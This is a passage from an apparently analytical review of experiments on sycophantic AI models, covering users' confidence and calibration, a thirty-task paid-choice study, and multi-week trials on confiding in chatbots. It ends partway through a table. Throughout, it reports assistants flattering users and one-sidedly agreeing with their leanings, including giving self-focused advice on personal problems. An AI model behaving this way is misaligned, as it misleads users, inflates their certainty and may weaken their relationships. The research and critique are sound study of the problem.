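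The same agreement would improve the calibration of someone who started out 10 points underconfident. Many people start out overconfident, however. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tried out its questions on people without an AI, who were right 47% of the time on average, with an average confidence of 64%.

Other features of an AI's reply can widen the gap between users' confidence and their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants saw an AI's answer and then its explanation. The explanation made them more confident, but their accuracy stayed at about 49%.

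### Agreement that has nothing to do with being right

It is often reasonable to become more confident when someone agrees. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and has an adviser who agrees with 80% of her correct answers and 20% of her incorrect ones. When this adviser agrees, the probability that she is right rises to:

(0.70 × 0.8) ÷ (0.70 × 0.8 + 0.30 × 0.2) = 0.56 ÷ 0.62 ≈ 0.90

If the adviser agrees with 80% of her right answers and 80% of her wrong ones, the same calculation gives 0.70, which is where she started, so the adviser's agreement should not change her confidence.

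Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested people with two kinds of adviser, one programmed to be accurate and the other to agree with the participant. Both were simple computer programs, not chatbots. Participants judged which of two boxes contained more dots, received advice and could then change their answer. Advice from the accurate adviser raised their accuracy by about 5 percentage points, while advice from the agreeing adviser lowered it by about 1 point. In a similar task on the dates of historical events, the accurate adviser reduced the average error by 9.7 years and the agreeing adviser reduced it by 1.5 years.

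Participants then chose which adviser to consult. Those who had never learned the right answers showed no overall preference between the accurate adviser and the agreeing one. Participants in the version of the dates task that gave the right answers chose the agreeing adviser only 17% of the time. People who ask a chatbot for help often do not find out whether its answer was right, so they may also have difficulty telling an accurate adviser from an agreeing one.

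*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence directly. Its 81 participants read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recorded recommendation that they believed came from an AI. For each participant, the recommendation supported their initial diagnosis in four cases and contradicted it in the other four, regardless of whether the diagnosis was right.

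When the recommendation supported participants' diagnosis, their confidence rose from 4.46 to 5.42. When it contradicted their diagnosis, their confidence hardly changed, from 4.42 to 4.34, but they switched to another diagnosis in 46% of cases, compared with 1% after support. The recommendation included reasons, so the rise in confidence reflects supporting arguments as well as agreement. The voice made no detectable difference, even though participants found one of the two voices much more human.

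Röthlingshöfer and colleagues take the uneven effect on confidence as evidence of confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to information that fits one's existing view. That reading is uncertain because the average confidence after contradiction combines two groups. People who kept their diagnosis became less confident, by 0.36 points, while those who switched were slightly more confident in their new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Switching diagnosis is also a larger response than moving one point on a confidence scale, so the people who switched did not ignore the contradicting information.

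The participants were mostly young, and the researchers recruited many through their own networks. Nobody scored the diagnoses, because the researchers had no medical training and no doctor had checked the cases. The experiment therefore cannot show how many mistakes the AI caused or prevented. It does suggest that making an AI contradict everyone would be a poor way to fix sycophancy, because people with the right diagnosis would often abandon it too.

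Expertise may not protect people from misleading agreement. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate measurements from tissue images with help from an AI. The pathologists gave more weight to wrong advice when it resembled their own wrong estimate and were more confident in the result. Rosbach and colleagues call this false confirmation.

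### Picking up an AI's confidence

A sycophantic reply often sounds certain as well as agreeable. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined whether an AI's stated confidence affects people's confidence in their own judgment. The researchers showed 270 Americans profiles from census data, listing details such as age, occupation and education, and asked whether the person in each profile earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants judged 40 profiles alone, 40 with an AI and another 40 alone.

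In the middle stage, participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and its stated confidence averaged 80%, so it was well calibrated. The participants were right 64% of the time.

Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it (*d* = −0.42 for the distance between the two) and was still closer than at the start after they returned to working alone (*d* = −0.30). Their accuracy did not change significantly between the stages.

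This made calibration worse for most participants. During the middle stage, 201 of the 270 were more confident than their accuracy justified but less confident than the AI, so moving towards the AI's confidence widened the gap between their own confidence and their accuracy. At the start, more confident participants tended to be slightly more accurate (*r* = 0.17), but that relationship was no longer detectable in the later stages.

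Half the participants learned after every answer whether it was right. This feedback weakened the drift toward the AI's confidence, and once the AI was gone, the gap between their confidence and the AI's was not significantly different from the gap at the start. Among participants without feedback, the effect persisted. But the stage without the AI followed directly after the others in a session of about half an hour, so the experiment does not show that the change lasts for days.

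Li and colleagues studied the effect of an AI's confidence, not of sycophancy. Their AI based its predictions only on the profiles, not on the participant's answers. All participants saw the same AI, and no control group worked without one. Most participants started out less confident than the AI, so practice alone could have brought their confidence closer to the AI's by raising it. Li and colleagues reply that some of the people who started out more confident than the AI became less confident. That is some evidence for their explanation, but unusually high ratings also tend to fall on a second measurement.

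If the explanation is right, a sycophantic assistant could raise users' confidence both by agreeing and by sounding sure. Li and colleagues suggest that a more cautious assistant might help overconfident users. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) also suggests this, based on an experiment on 300 people in which one version of the AI gave overly cautious probabilities.

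## An experiment with paid choices in thirty tasks

In the experiments on quarrels and politics, participants had nothing at stake in their answers. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann of Carnegie Mellon University tested whether sycophancy also affects choices with money at stake. The default assistant favoured users' initial leanings, but on average it moved users' choices away from those leanings. A more sycophantic assistant left choices about where they would have been without a conversation.

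### Thirty decisions

The preregistered experiment had 1,510 participants in the United States, each of whom completed ten tasks drawn at random from thirty. The tasks came from an earlier study by Enke and colleagues, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that suited a particular result. Participants had to decide, for example:

- how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund
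- how many dull counting jobs to take on at 25 cents each
- how much of $3 to send to a stranger
- how much tax an imaginary person owes
- whether to support a policy that raises household incomes by $5,000 but causes 10% inflation

In 24 of the tasks, the choice could affect what the participant or someone else received, often by up to about $3. The other six, including the one on inflation policy, were hypothetical or unpaid.

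Each task had four steps:

1. The participant read the task, answered two comprehension questions and said which of two ways they were leaning, such as "Send little or nothing" or "Send a substantial amount".
2. The software assigned them at random to a default assistant, a more sycophantic assistant or no chat. Everyone did three or four tasks in each condition.
3. Those with an assistant talked to it for between two and a half and four minutes. The conversation opened with a ready-made message that described the task and the participant's leaning. In 86% of conversations the participant sent it unchanged.
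4. The participant made a final choice and said how certain they were that it was the best one.

Both assistants ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, with instructions to be friendly and brief. The more sycophantic one was also instructed, in an extra sentence, to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning" and in their reasons. This instruction is gentler than the one in the quarrel experiments.

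### The gap between two groups

Polarization of choices is the gap in average final choice between people who first leaned one way and people who first leaned the other. The gap grows if an assistant pushes everyone further the way they already leaned, and shrinks if it draws them back, which is called depolarization.

In the dictator game, for example, the participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. The stranger receives double that amount, except that there is a 10% chance of the money getting lost on the way. Suppose that without a chat, people who leaned towards giving send $1.93 on average, and people who leaned towards keeping the money send $0.90. The polarization of choices is then the difference, $1.03.

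| First leaning | No chat | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a substantial amount | $1.93 | $1.82 | $1.92 |
| Send little or nothing | $0.90 | $1.00 | $0.92 |
| Gap | $1.03 | $0.82 | $1.00 |

These amounts are invented, but if their standard deviation is $1, the gap and the changes match the averages Conlon and Schwardmann found across all thirty tasks. They divided the choices in each task by their standard deviation so they could combine dollars, hours and percentages.

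The gap is a difference between averages, so it does not show how many people an assistant influenced. It could shrink because most people moved by a few cents or because a few people changed sides.

### How sycophantic the default assistant was

To measure sycophancy, Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up, such as "the task can feel a little boring" against taking on more counting jobs. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read about 10,000 conversations and marked which of these arguments the assistant had raised.

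Conlon and Schwardmann report that the default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Their regression coefficients imply a difference half that size. The assistant raised a typical argument for the higher choice in 41% of conversations with people who leaned that way and in 27% of conversations with people who did not. For arguments in favour of the lower choice, the rates were 39% and 25%. Each difference is about 14 points, and the reported 29 is their sum. Halving the 59 points they report for the more sycophantic assistant in the same way gives about 29.

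On average, 62% of the default assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% of the more sycophantic assistant's. Even the more sycophantic assistant usually gave users some reason to reconsider.

Claude also rated the default assistant as more agreeable than disagreeable, and more flattering than critical, in all thirty tasks. Four research assistants who rated a sample of 160 conversations found it only mildly sycophantic. On scales from 1 to 9, where 5 was neutral, they gave it an average of 5.8 for agreement and 5.4 for flattery, compared with Claude's averages of 7.5 and 6.3 for the same conversations.

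### Choices, accuracy and certainty

The default assistant reduced the polarization of choices by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.28), or about a fifth of the gap without a chat. People on both sides moved by similar amounts.

The estimated effect was depolarizing in 25 of the thirty tasks. Ten of those estimates were statistically significant at the 10% level, a lenient threshold that chance alone would meet one time in ten. By the same threshold, the default assistant increased polarization in one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee. If there were no real effects, about three of the thirty estimates would be significant, split between the two directions. Ten significant depolarizing effects are far more than chance would produce, but chance could easily explain the one increase in polarization.

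The table shows the difference between each assistant and no chat, in standard deviations. The figures are adjusted for differences between people and between tasks, which is why the first is 0.21 rather than 0.22.

| Outcome | Default assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Polarization of choices | −0.21 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Error in tasks with a right answer | −0.12 | −0.04 (not significant) |
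| Certainty, tasks with a right answer | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Certainty, other tasks | +0.12 | +0.19 |
| Polarization of confidence in the first leaning | −0.05 (not significant) | +0.12 |

Sycophancy pushed people towards their first leanings. The two assistants differed only in one sentence of their instructions, and that sentence removed most of the depolarization. But the more sycophantic assistant did not make choices more polarized than they were without a chat. The confidence interval for its effect was −0.10 to 0.04 before the adjustment, so any average increase in polarization was probably very small.

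That average combines different results for the two models. With GPT-4o, the more sycophantic assistant still reduced polarization, by 0.09. With the newer GPT-5.2, it did not reduce polarization, although the same model without the extra sentence had reduced it by 0.24.

The last row of the table, on certainty, is less reassuring than the first. Participants said how sure they were that the best choice lay above rather than below a set point on the scale, such as $1.50 in the dictator game. After talking to the more sycophantic assistant, people who leaned in opposite directions were further apart on this question than people who had talked to nobody. They had grown surer that their side was right, which their choices alone would not have shown because those had not become more extreme. Rathje and colleagues found a similar rise in certainty in political conversations.

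Conlon and Schwardmann's own results cast doubt on their use of rising certainty as a sign that the default assistant improved decisions in tasks without a right answer. The more sycophantic assistant gave users a less balanced set of arguments than the default assistant did, yet raised their certainty more. In the tasks with a right answer, it raised certainty at least as much as the default assistant did, but its benefit for accuracy was smaller or no different, depending on the statistical adjustment. The good evidence that the default assistant improved judgment therefore comes from the seven tasks with a right answer. In the dictator game, for example, nobody can say whether a generous person who gives 11 cents less has made a better decision.

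### Information against flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the default assistant gives people useful information as well as approval, and that the information has more influence. One of their tasks shows how this could work. A Red Bag holds 60% red marbles and 40% blue ones, and a Blue Bag holds the reverse. Someone has picked one bag, with the Blue Bag twice as likely to be picked, and has drawn a red marble from it. The participant has to estimate the probability that it is the Red Bag. By Bayes' rule, the answer is:

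(1/3 × 0.6) ÷ (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 0.20 ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.43

Someone who leans towards the Red Bag has probably noticed the red marble but given too little weight to the Blue Bag's higher starting probability. A mildly sycophantic assistant might agree that a red marble points to the Red Bag, then mention that the Blue Bag was more likely to be picked in the first place. She already knows the first argument, so the second could influence her more, even if the assistant spends more words on the first.

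One participant, who leaned towards taking on more counting jobs, asked the default assistant about doing 20. The assistant calculated that they would take 20 to 40 minutes and pay $5, and warned that the work might drag. The participant chose 10.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest two more reasons why information might prevail. A little validation may make people more willing to listen to the arguments that follow, and users may have learned to discount an assistant's praise, as employers discount good grades from a school where everyone gets an A. The experiment did not test either idea directly.

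Some evidence supports the emphasis on information. In conversations where more of the assistant's arguments favoured the user's leaning, the user tended to end up closer to that leaning. The balance of arguments predicted choices better than agreement did, and flattery predicted them least. Rathje and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about political opinions. But the participants' own messages shaped what the assistant said. A person set on giving away $3 may have drawn out more supporting arguments and would have given the money anyway. Conlon and Schwardmann partly address this by rating only the assistants' first replies to the ready-made messages. The tasks where those replies were more one-sided also showed less depolarization.

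### Other explanations for the fall in polarization

The more sycophantic assistant left people's choices more polarized than the default assistant did. If flattery had made people suspicious and led them to rethink, their choices should have been less polarized with the more sycophantic assistant.

Participants used both assistants, so the default one might have seemed critical by contrast with the other. Its effect should then have appeared mainly in later tasks, after people had used the other assistant. Polarization fell by 0.18 in the first five tasks and 0.24 in the last five, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

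People who chatted also had about three more minutes to think than people who did not. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that what the assistant said made a difference, and that depolarization was no greater in tasks where people took longer. Thinking time is therefore not the whole explanation, but it may account for some of the difference between chatting and not chatting. This could have been measured with a control group that talked to an assistant about something irrelevant, like the pet chat in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues.

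The chat might also have made choices more random, which draws the averages of two opposing groups together. The problem is most serious in the three tasks with only two options, such as whether to cooperate with a partner. If someone leans towards cooperating and would have done so anyway, the assistant can change her choice only by reversing it, which counts as depolarization. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these three tasks with participants' certainty about the right option, the overall effect fell from 0.21 to a more cautious 0.13 (confidence interval 0.06 to 0.21). Randomness is unlikely to explain the remaining effect, because random choices would not have made people more accurate.

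The task about selling a carbon offset also had a wording error. Its buttons implied that people who valued the offset more should ask for less money, when they should ask for more. Without this task, the depolarization is slightly larger.

### What researchers expected

Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields to predict the result. After reading a description of the experiment, 85% correctly predicted that a chatbot similar to ChatGPT would be sycophantic in it. When told to assume that it was sycophantic, 82.3% of all 249 expected it to increase the polarization of choices, and only 10% expected a fall at least as large as the 0.13 that Conlon and Schwardmann used for the comparison.

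About three-quarters of the researchers who predicted depolarization expected sycophancy to backfire, so that more sycophancy would produce more depolarization. Only six people predicted the experiment's result, that a sycophantic assistant depolarizes choices even though sycophancy itself pushes them toward polarization.

The survey counters the objection that nobody would have expected harm in such tasks. But it may overstate how strongly researchers expected it, because the question drew their attention to sycophancy and left them to imagine whatever else the assistant might say. Among the 110 who then made predictions for individual tasks, the average predicted rise was only 0.08 standard deviations.

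### Whether other assistants would do the same

Other products might still polarize choices if the default assistant was unusually low in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment, two for each task, to 54 other models from eight companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. All of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% were less sycophantic than the default assistant, and none matched the experiment's more sycophantic assistant, which had not polarized choices. Sycophancy rose slightly among models released since 2024, but the rise could be due to chance. Even if it continued, models would take about ten years to reach the more sycophantic assistant's level.

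Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the market is not heading towards assistants that polarize choices, and add that participants showed no extra demand for the more sycophantic assistant. Their comparison of models is reasonable evidence of how the models respond to these particular messages, but weaker evidence of how they behave in general, because every model received the same instruction to be friendly and brief. The ratings also cover only first replies, so they would miss a model that gives way after the user insists. In 24% of cases, the reply contained none of the arguments Claude was looking for, and the researchers scored it as perfectly balanced, which makes the models look more alike. They also accessed the models through the developers' API, which tests by Klem and Peters suggest may understate how sycophantic the consumer websites are. Conlon and Schwardmann collected replies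 from ChatGPT itself as a check, but not from the other companies' websites.

### Which decisions the result covers

Conlon and Schwardmann released the study as a working paper through CEPR and CESifo, two economics research networks. No one seems to have published a reply yet, so the main objections come from the study's design and the limitations described in the paper.

Many of the tasks were unfamiliar, and few people have a settled view on how picky to be in an imaginary fishing contest or what a coin-toss hint is worth, so an assistant that explains the problem can help a lot. The depolarization was about twice as large when participants had got a comprehension question wrong (0.36 against 0.19), though the difference was not statistically significant. The ready-made message also gave the assistant a fair summary of the problem. When someone is deciding whether to leave a job or a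 marriage, she understands the situation far better than the assistant does, and its advice depends on what she chooses to tell it.

Participants had also formed their leanings only a minute or so earlier. These leanings predicted their choices well, but participants had not defended them to friends or built plans around them. The ready-made message was tentative too, with the wording "I'm leaning toward" and no reasons. Given Dubois and colleagues' findings about phrasing, the same assistant might have been more one-sided with someone who had already made up their mind.

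Most of these tasks reflected little on the participant as a person. A poor forecast of a company's earnings is less embarrassing than being wrong about a quarrel with one's sister. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects where people's identity or ego is involved, and cite the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues as suggestive evidence.

Eight of the thirty tasks involved a moral or social choice, such as giving money away or being honest with a customer. According to the abstract, depolarization occurred in both moral and non-moral tasks, but the evidence for the moral ones is weak. With the adjustment for two-option tasks, the default assistant reduced polarization in the moral tasks by 0.07, with a confidence interval from a fall of 0.21 to a rise of 0.07. For the more sycophantic assistant, the estimate was a rise of 0.08, which was also not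 significant. Neither result differs reliably from the one for non-moral tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether moral choices are an exception.

The range of tasks is still the study's main strength. Saving, investing, working for pay and supporting a policy are ordinary decisions, and most people use a default assistant to think about them. For such decisions, a three-minute conversation with a mildly sycophantic assistant seems more likely to moderate a person's first leaning than to strengthen it. Participants made each decision only once, so the experiment does not show what happens when someone brings the same worry to an assistant every day.

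## Trials that lasted weeks

People who confide in a chatbot may go back to it several times a week, and in between they talk to friends and relatives who can disagree with them. Ibrahim and colleagues studied repeated use in a three-week trial. Compared with people who used a neutral assistant, those who used a sycophantic one were slightly more inclined to take personal problems to it and slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people.

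Three shorter studies led up to the trial. All four studies were preregistered and ran between January and April 2026, with American adults recruited through Prolific. Every assistant used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, with different instructions. Ibrahim and colleagues have released the results as a working paper.

### What people want from friends and from chatbots

In study 1, 228 people described a personal situation they wanted advice on. About half rated how important it would be to get various kinds of support from someone close to them, and the rest rated how important it would be to get the same support from an AI chatbot. In study 2, 391 people described a situation, discussed it with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, and rated the support they received.

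| Kind of support | Study 1: wanted more from a close person than from AI (*d*) | Study 2: sycophantic assistant rated above neutral (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about what to do) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 (not significant) | 0.07 (not significant) |

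People mainly looked to their friends and families for emotional and esteem support, and the sycophantic assistant did best on these two kinds of support. Its users rated its practical advice no lower than the neutral assistant's, but nobody checked whether the advice was equally good.

Nobody in study 2 rated a friend, so the second column does not show that the assistant gave as much support as a friend would. The neutral assistant was also bound to score low on validation because the researchers had removed validating language from its replies. A considerate person who disagreed with someone would still use some validating language.

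### Expecting a friend to be hard work

In study 3, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally ask for advice about their situation. They discussed the situation with one of the two assistants and then rated how they expected a conversation with that person to go. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They were also more likely to feel they had already discussed the situation enough (*d* = 0.26).

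With a sample of this size, the first effect has a confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.34, so it could be very small. Both effects were somewhat larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner.

The study had no group that skipped the chat, and it measured expectations only afterwards, so either assistant, or both, could have caused the difference. The sycophantic assistant may have made talking to friends seem like more effort. The neutral assistant may have made it seem easier, since people who have just read several views of their problem may find it simpler to explain.

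Participants were also predicting a conversation that the researchers did not observe. Feeling that one has talked enough can be good if the problem is settled. It is more worrying if the assistant has approved of something unwise, because the user may then not talk to a friend who would have objected.

### Twelve conversations in three weeks

For study 4, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one, a challenging one or no AI. The sample matched the American census on age, gender and ethnicity. Those with an assistant had four conversations a week, of 7 to 20 turns each, for three weeks. They chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The assistant kept no memory of earlier conversations.

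Every topic involved a possibly unwise action that the user had taken or was considering. Ibrahim and colleagues chose these topics because uncritical approval could do harm, and because the assistants' replies were most likely to differ on them. The results may therefore overstate the effect on people who mostly ask chatbots about ordinary things.

The researchers named four main outcomes in advance, and the sycophantic and neutral groups differed on one of them. Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their assistant and from close friends and family. Participants still preferred to ask friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group (*d* = 0.19).

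This difference appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which is evidence that the effect persists while people keep using the assistant, but not that each conversation adds to it. The survey before the trial asked about "an AI chatbot" in general, whereas the weekly surveys asked about the participant's own assistant, so the answers do not directly show how far anyone moved from where they started. The difference between the groups does not depend on comparing the earlier and later surveys, and it remained when the researchers adjusted for the earlier answers.

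Participants also rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, averaging 5.51 out of 7 with the sycophantic assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one (*d* = 0.20). The difference is equivalent to 19 in every 100 people answering one point lower. Both groups were fairly satisfied, and these averages do not show that satisfaction fell from week to week.

Satisfaction was a preregistered exploratory measure, one of many secondary outcomes. The result remained significant after correction for comparing several groups (adjusted *p* = 0.022), but it needs to be replicated in a study designed with satisfaction as a main outcome.

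### What did not change

Over the three weeks, the sycophantic group did not spend detectably less time with other people than the neutral group (*d* = −0.03), even if the assistant made their social lives less satisfying.

The other three main outcomes also showed no significant difference: how well participants felt other people understood them (*d* = −0.08); intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that one's own views may be wrong (*d* = 0.01); and whether participants rated themselves above the average person (*d* = 0.06). Participants with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves a little more favourably relative to specific people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but that could be chance (*p* = 0.08).

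The trial had about 340 people in each group, enough to make an effect of 0.3 on any of these outcomes very unlikely, but not enough to rule out an effect of 0.1. The result on self-ratings does not fit well with the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which people thought better of themselves after one sycophantic conversation about politics. That effect may wear off quickly or depend on the topic.

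In earlier research, people who felt understood by a partner became more willing to admit that they might be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the sycophantic assistant made people feel understood, but it did not increase their humility or bring the other benefits that usually follow from feeling understood by a person. The sycophantic group felt better straight after their conversations, but their general emotional well-being did not differ from that of the neutral or challenging groups.

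### The challenging assistant and the group without AI

After each conversation, people who used the sycophantic assistant felt more understood than people who used either of the other assistants. They also found the conversation more helpful, felt better and intended more strongly to follow the advice.

People with the sycophantic assistant were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one, so much of the difference between the first two groups probably comes from the challenging assistant raising doubts. The same may be true of the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The certainty ratings in study 2 do not conflict with this, because participants were rating the assistant's support.

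The group without AI could have shown whether a sycophantic assistant leaves people worse off than no assistant. But this group took only the first and last surveys, so it had no weekly ratings, and the text of the article gives no results for it. Satisfaction in the sycophantic group was therefore shown to be lower only in comparison with the neutral group. Talking problems over with a neutral assistant might have improved people's social lives, in which case the sycophantic assistant may have failed to provide that benefit without doing any harm.

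### Why satisfaction was lower

Ibrahim and colleagues think people came to judge their friends against the chatbot. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the difference was only 0.13 points. The researchers used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the sycophantic group's lower satisfaction was explained by this smaller difference.

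A mediation analysis multiplies two quantities. The first is how far the assistant changed the proposed cause, which here is 0.56 − 0.13 = 0.43 points. The second is how much satisfaction differs between people in the same group whose lead differs by one point. The published result implies that this is about 0.18, which gives:

0.43 × 0.18 ≈ 0.08

The whole difference in satisfaction was 0.19 points, so the narrower lead accounts for 41% of it, on the researchers' more exact figures.

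Random assignment supports a causal reading of the first quantity but not the second. Suppose a woman falls out with her best friend in the second week. She feels less understood by other people, so their lead over the chatbot shrinks, and she becomes less happy with her social life. The chatbot caused neither change, but cases like hers increase the second quantity and make the narrower lead look like a cause of dissatisfaction.

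The risk is considerable here because the lead depends partly on how well people feel their friends and families understand them, which is close to social satisfaction itself. The sycophantic assistant mainly changed the other part, how well people felt the assistant understood them, and that part alone did not account for the lower satisfaction. Ibrahim and colleagues take this as a sign that the comparison between the two matters, but the same result would also be expected if people's satisfaction depended mostly on their friends.

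After the researchers adjusted for the narrower lead, the difference in satisfaction was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). But more than half of the original difference remained, and the trial may have been too small to distinguish it from chance, so the result doesn't show that the lead explains the whole difference.

The team ran the same kind of analysis on people's inclination to ask the assistant for advice. Feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect on this inclination, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and feeling good for 34%. These percentages add up to 141% because the three factors are correlated and their contributions overlap, so they can't be read as separate shares. To find out whether feeling understood is the cause, researchers would have to vary it independently of agreement, for instance with an assistant that shows it understands the user's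 situation and then disagrees.

A different explanation is that people followed the advice. The sycophantic assistant's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the other two assistants' advice, and its users were more inclined to act on it. Someone who takes such advice may find conversations with her family less satisfying because they have actually become worse. The team found no effect on blame, but that does not rule out this explanation, because advice can harm a relationship without making anyone blame the other person.

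### Whether people act on the advice

This explanation requires that people do what a chatbot suggests, and there is some evidence that they do. *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, examined people who had talked to an AI for 20 minutes about topics such as their health, careers and relationships. According to *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), the participants later reported following the AI's advice. The 2025 study also found that the advice did not improve their well-being.

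That study did not compare a sycophantic assistant with another kind, so it cannot show whether people follow sycophantic advice more often or whether such advice turns out worse. It also relied on what people said they had done. But its finding on well-being agrees with the three-week trial, where the kind of assistant made no difference to how people felt in general.

### A month of ChatGPT

In the longest of these trials, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. They also varied whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT, but not how sycophantic it was. Fang and colleagues published the results for typing and speaking in 2025. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, August 2026) examined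 whether the 28 days of conversations had changed whom people wanted to talk to about personal issues.

Participants said separately whether they would choose an AI and whether they would choose a person, so they could pick both.

| Daily topic | Would choose AI: first day → last day | Would choose a person: first day → last day |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
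| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Preference for a person over AI fell among people who discussed personal matters or chose their own topics, and hardly changed among those who discussed non-personal topics. The fall was significantly larger in the personal group than in the non-personal group. Choosing one's own topics is closest to ordinary use, but the fall in that group was not reliably different from the non-personal group's.

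In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the neutral group also spent three weeks discussing personal problems with an AI, and may have moved towards it for that reason alone. If so, the *d* of 0.19 measures only the additional shift due to sycophancy, and the total effect of confiding in a sycophantic assistant would be larger.

Shi and colleagues analysed only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled in the four-week trial, mostly because the others had skipped surveys or daily conversations. Among those analysed, 31.6% of the personal group and 20.2% of the non-personal group would already have chosen AI at the start. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference if the groups were about equal in size. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have dropped out of the personal group more often. The researchers adjusted for first-day preferences, but those who stayed may also have been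 more open to changing their minds.

Shi and colleagues had AI models classify the messages, and found that people whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to choose AI at the end. An increase of one standard deviation in validation went with about twice the odds. This is weak evidence about sycophancy, because 12 of the 13 behaviours they examined predicted the final preference, and how often participants shared their problems predicted it almost as strongly as validation did. Someone who already likes confiding in ChatGPT will tell it more and get more sympathy in return. Validation is also not sycophantic when the person's feelings make sense.

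### Conversations with a stranger

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments that help to interpret the shift towards AI. Participants recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or with another participant. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other, regardless of their preference, for a five-minute text chat. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. The researchers told both the AI and the human listeners to be supportive and empathetic.

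Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose it again. However, their counts suggest that most of the difference came from those who had talked to a person. In that group, the share who preferred an AI fell by about 17 percentage points, from 62% before the chat. Among those who had talked to an AI, it rose by only about 2 points, from about 68%.

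Many participants found that a stranger judged them less than they had feared. This is more hopeful than the paper's emphasis suggests, since five minutes with a sympathetic stranger changed more minds than five minutes with an AI. But friends may be less patient than a stranger who has been told to be kind, and an assistant that is always available may give people fewer chances to find out how their friends would respond.

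### Memory and repeated use

People in the three-week trial felt slightly more understood by the assistants as the weeks went by, even though the assistants had no memory of earlier conversations. This feeling grew in both the sycophantic and neutral groups, but more slowly in the neutral one. It was the only rating collected after each conversation that rose, while the others stayed level or declined slightly.

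Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested the effect of a chatbot's memory in a five-day trial. The 992 participants discussed relationship problems with it for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One version had no information about the user, one received summaries of earlier conversations, and one received a profile based on a questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. But personalisation did affect what people were willing to tell the chatbot and how they received its advice.

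The researchers did not vary sycophancy. After a pilot, they changed the instructions for all three versions because the model had been heightening the emotion in some conversations, so their results describe a chatbot they had already restrained. Akbulut and colleagues also describe a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues, in which the chatbot's memory of earlier chats had no effect on people's social or emotional health but led them to see it more as a friend and less as a tool.

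Memory could still matter by changing how the assistant behaves. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that personalised models may agree with their users more. If so, people who use a commercial assistant with memory switched on may get more approval as the months pass, whereas participants in the three-week trial got about the same amount in every session.

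## What users trust, rate highly and choose

Participants in the longer trials had to use the assistant the researchers gave them. Ordinary users can switch assistants, and developers train their models partly on people's judgments of replies, so what users like may influence how sycophantic assistants become. Most experiments find that people prefer a sycophantic assistant to one that challenges them. This may be because they want more agreement than assistants already give, or only because they dislike being told they are wrong.

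### Ratings after a quarrel

In their experiments on quarrels, Cheng and colleagues also asked participants how good the reply was, how much they trusted the adviser and how likely they were to return with similar questions. They asked about trust in the adviser's ability and trust in its integrity separately. The table shows how much higher the sycophantic group's ratings were than the critical group's on a 7-point scale.

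| Rating | Imagined quarrels, 2a | Imagined quarrels, 2b | Real quarrels, 3 (95% confidence interval) |
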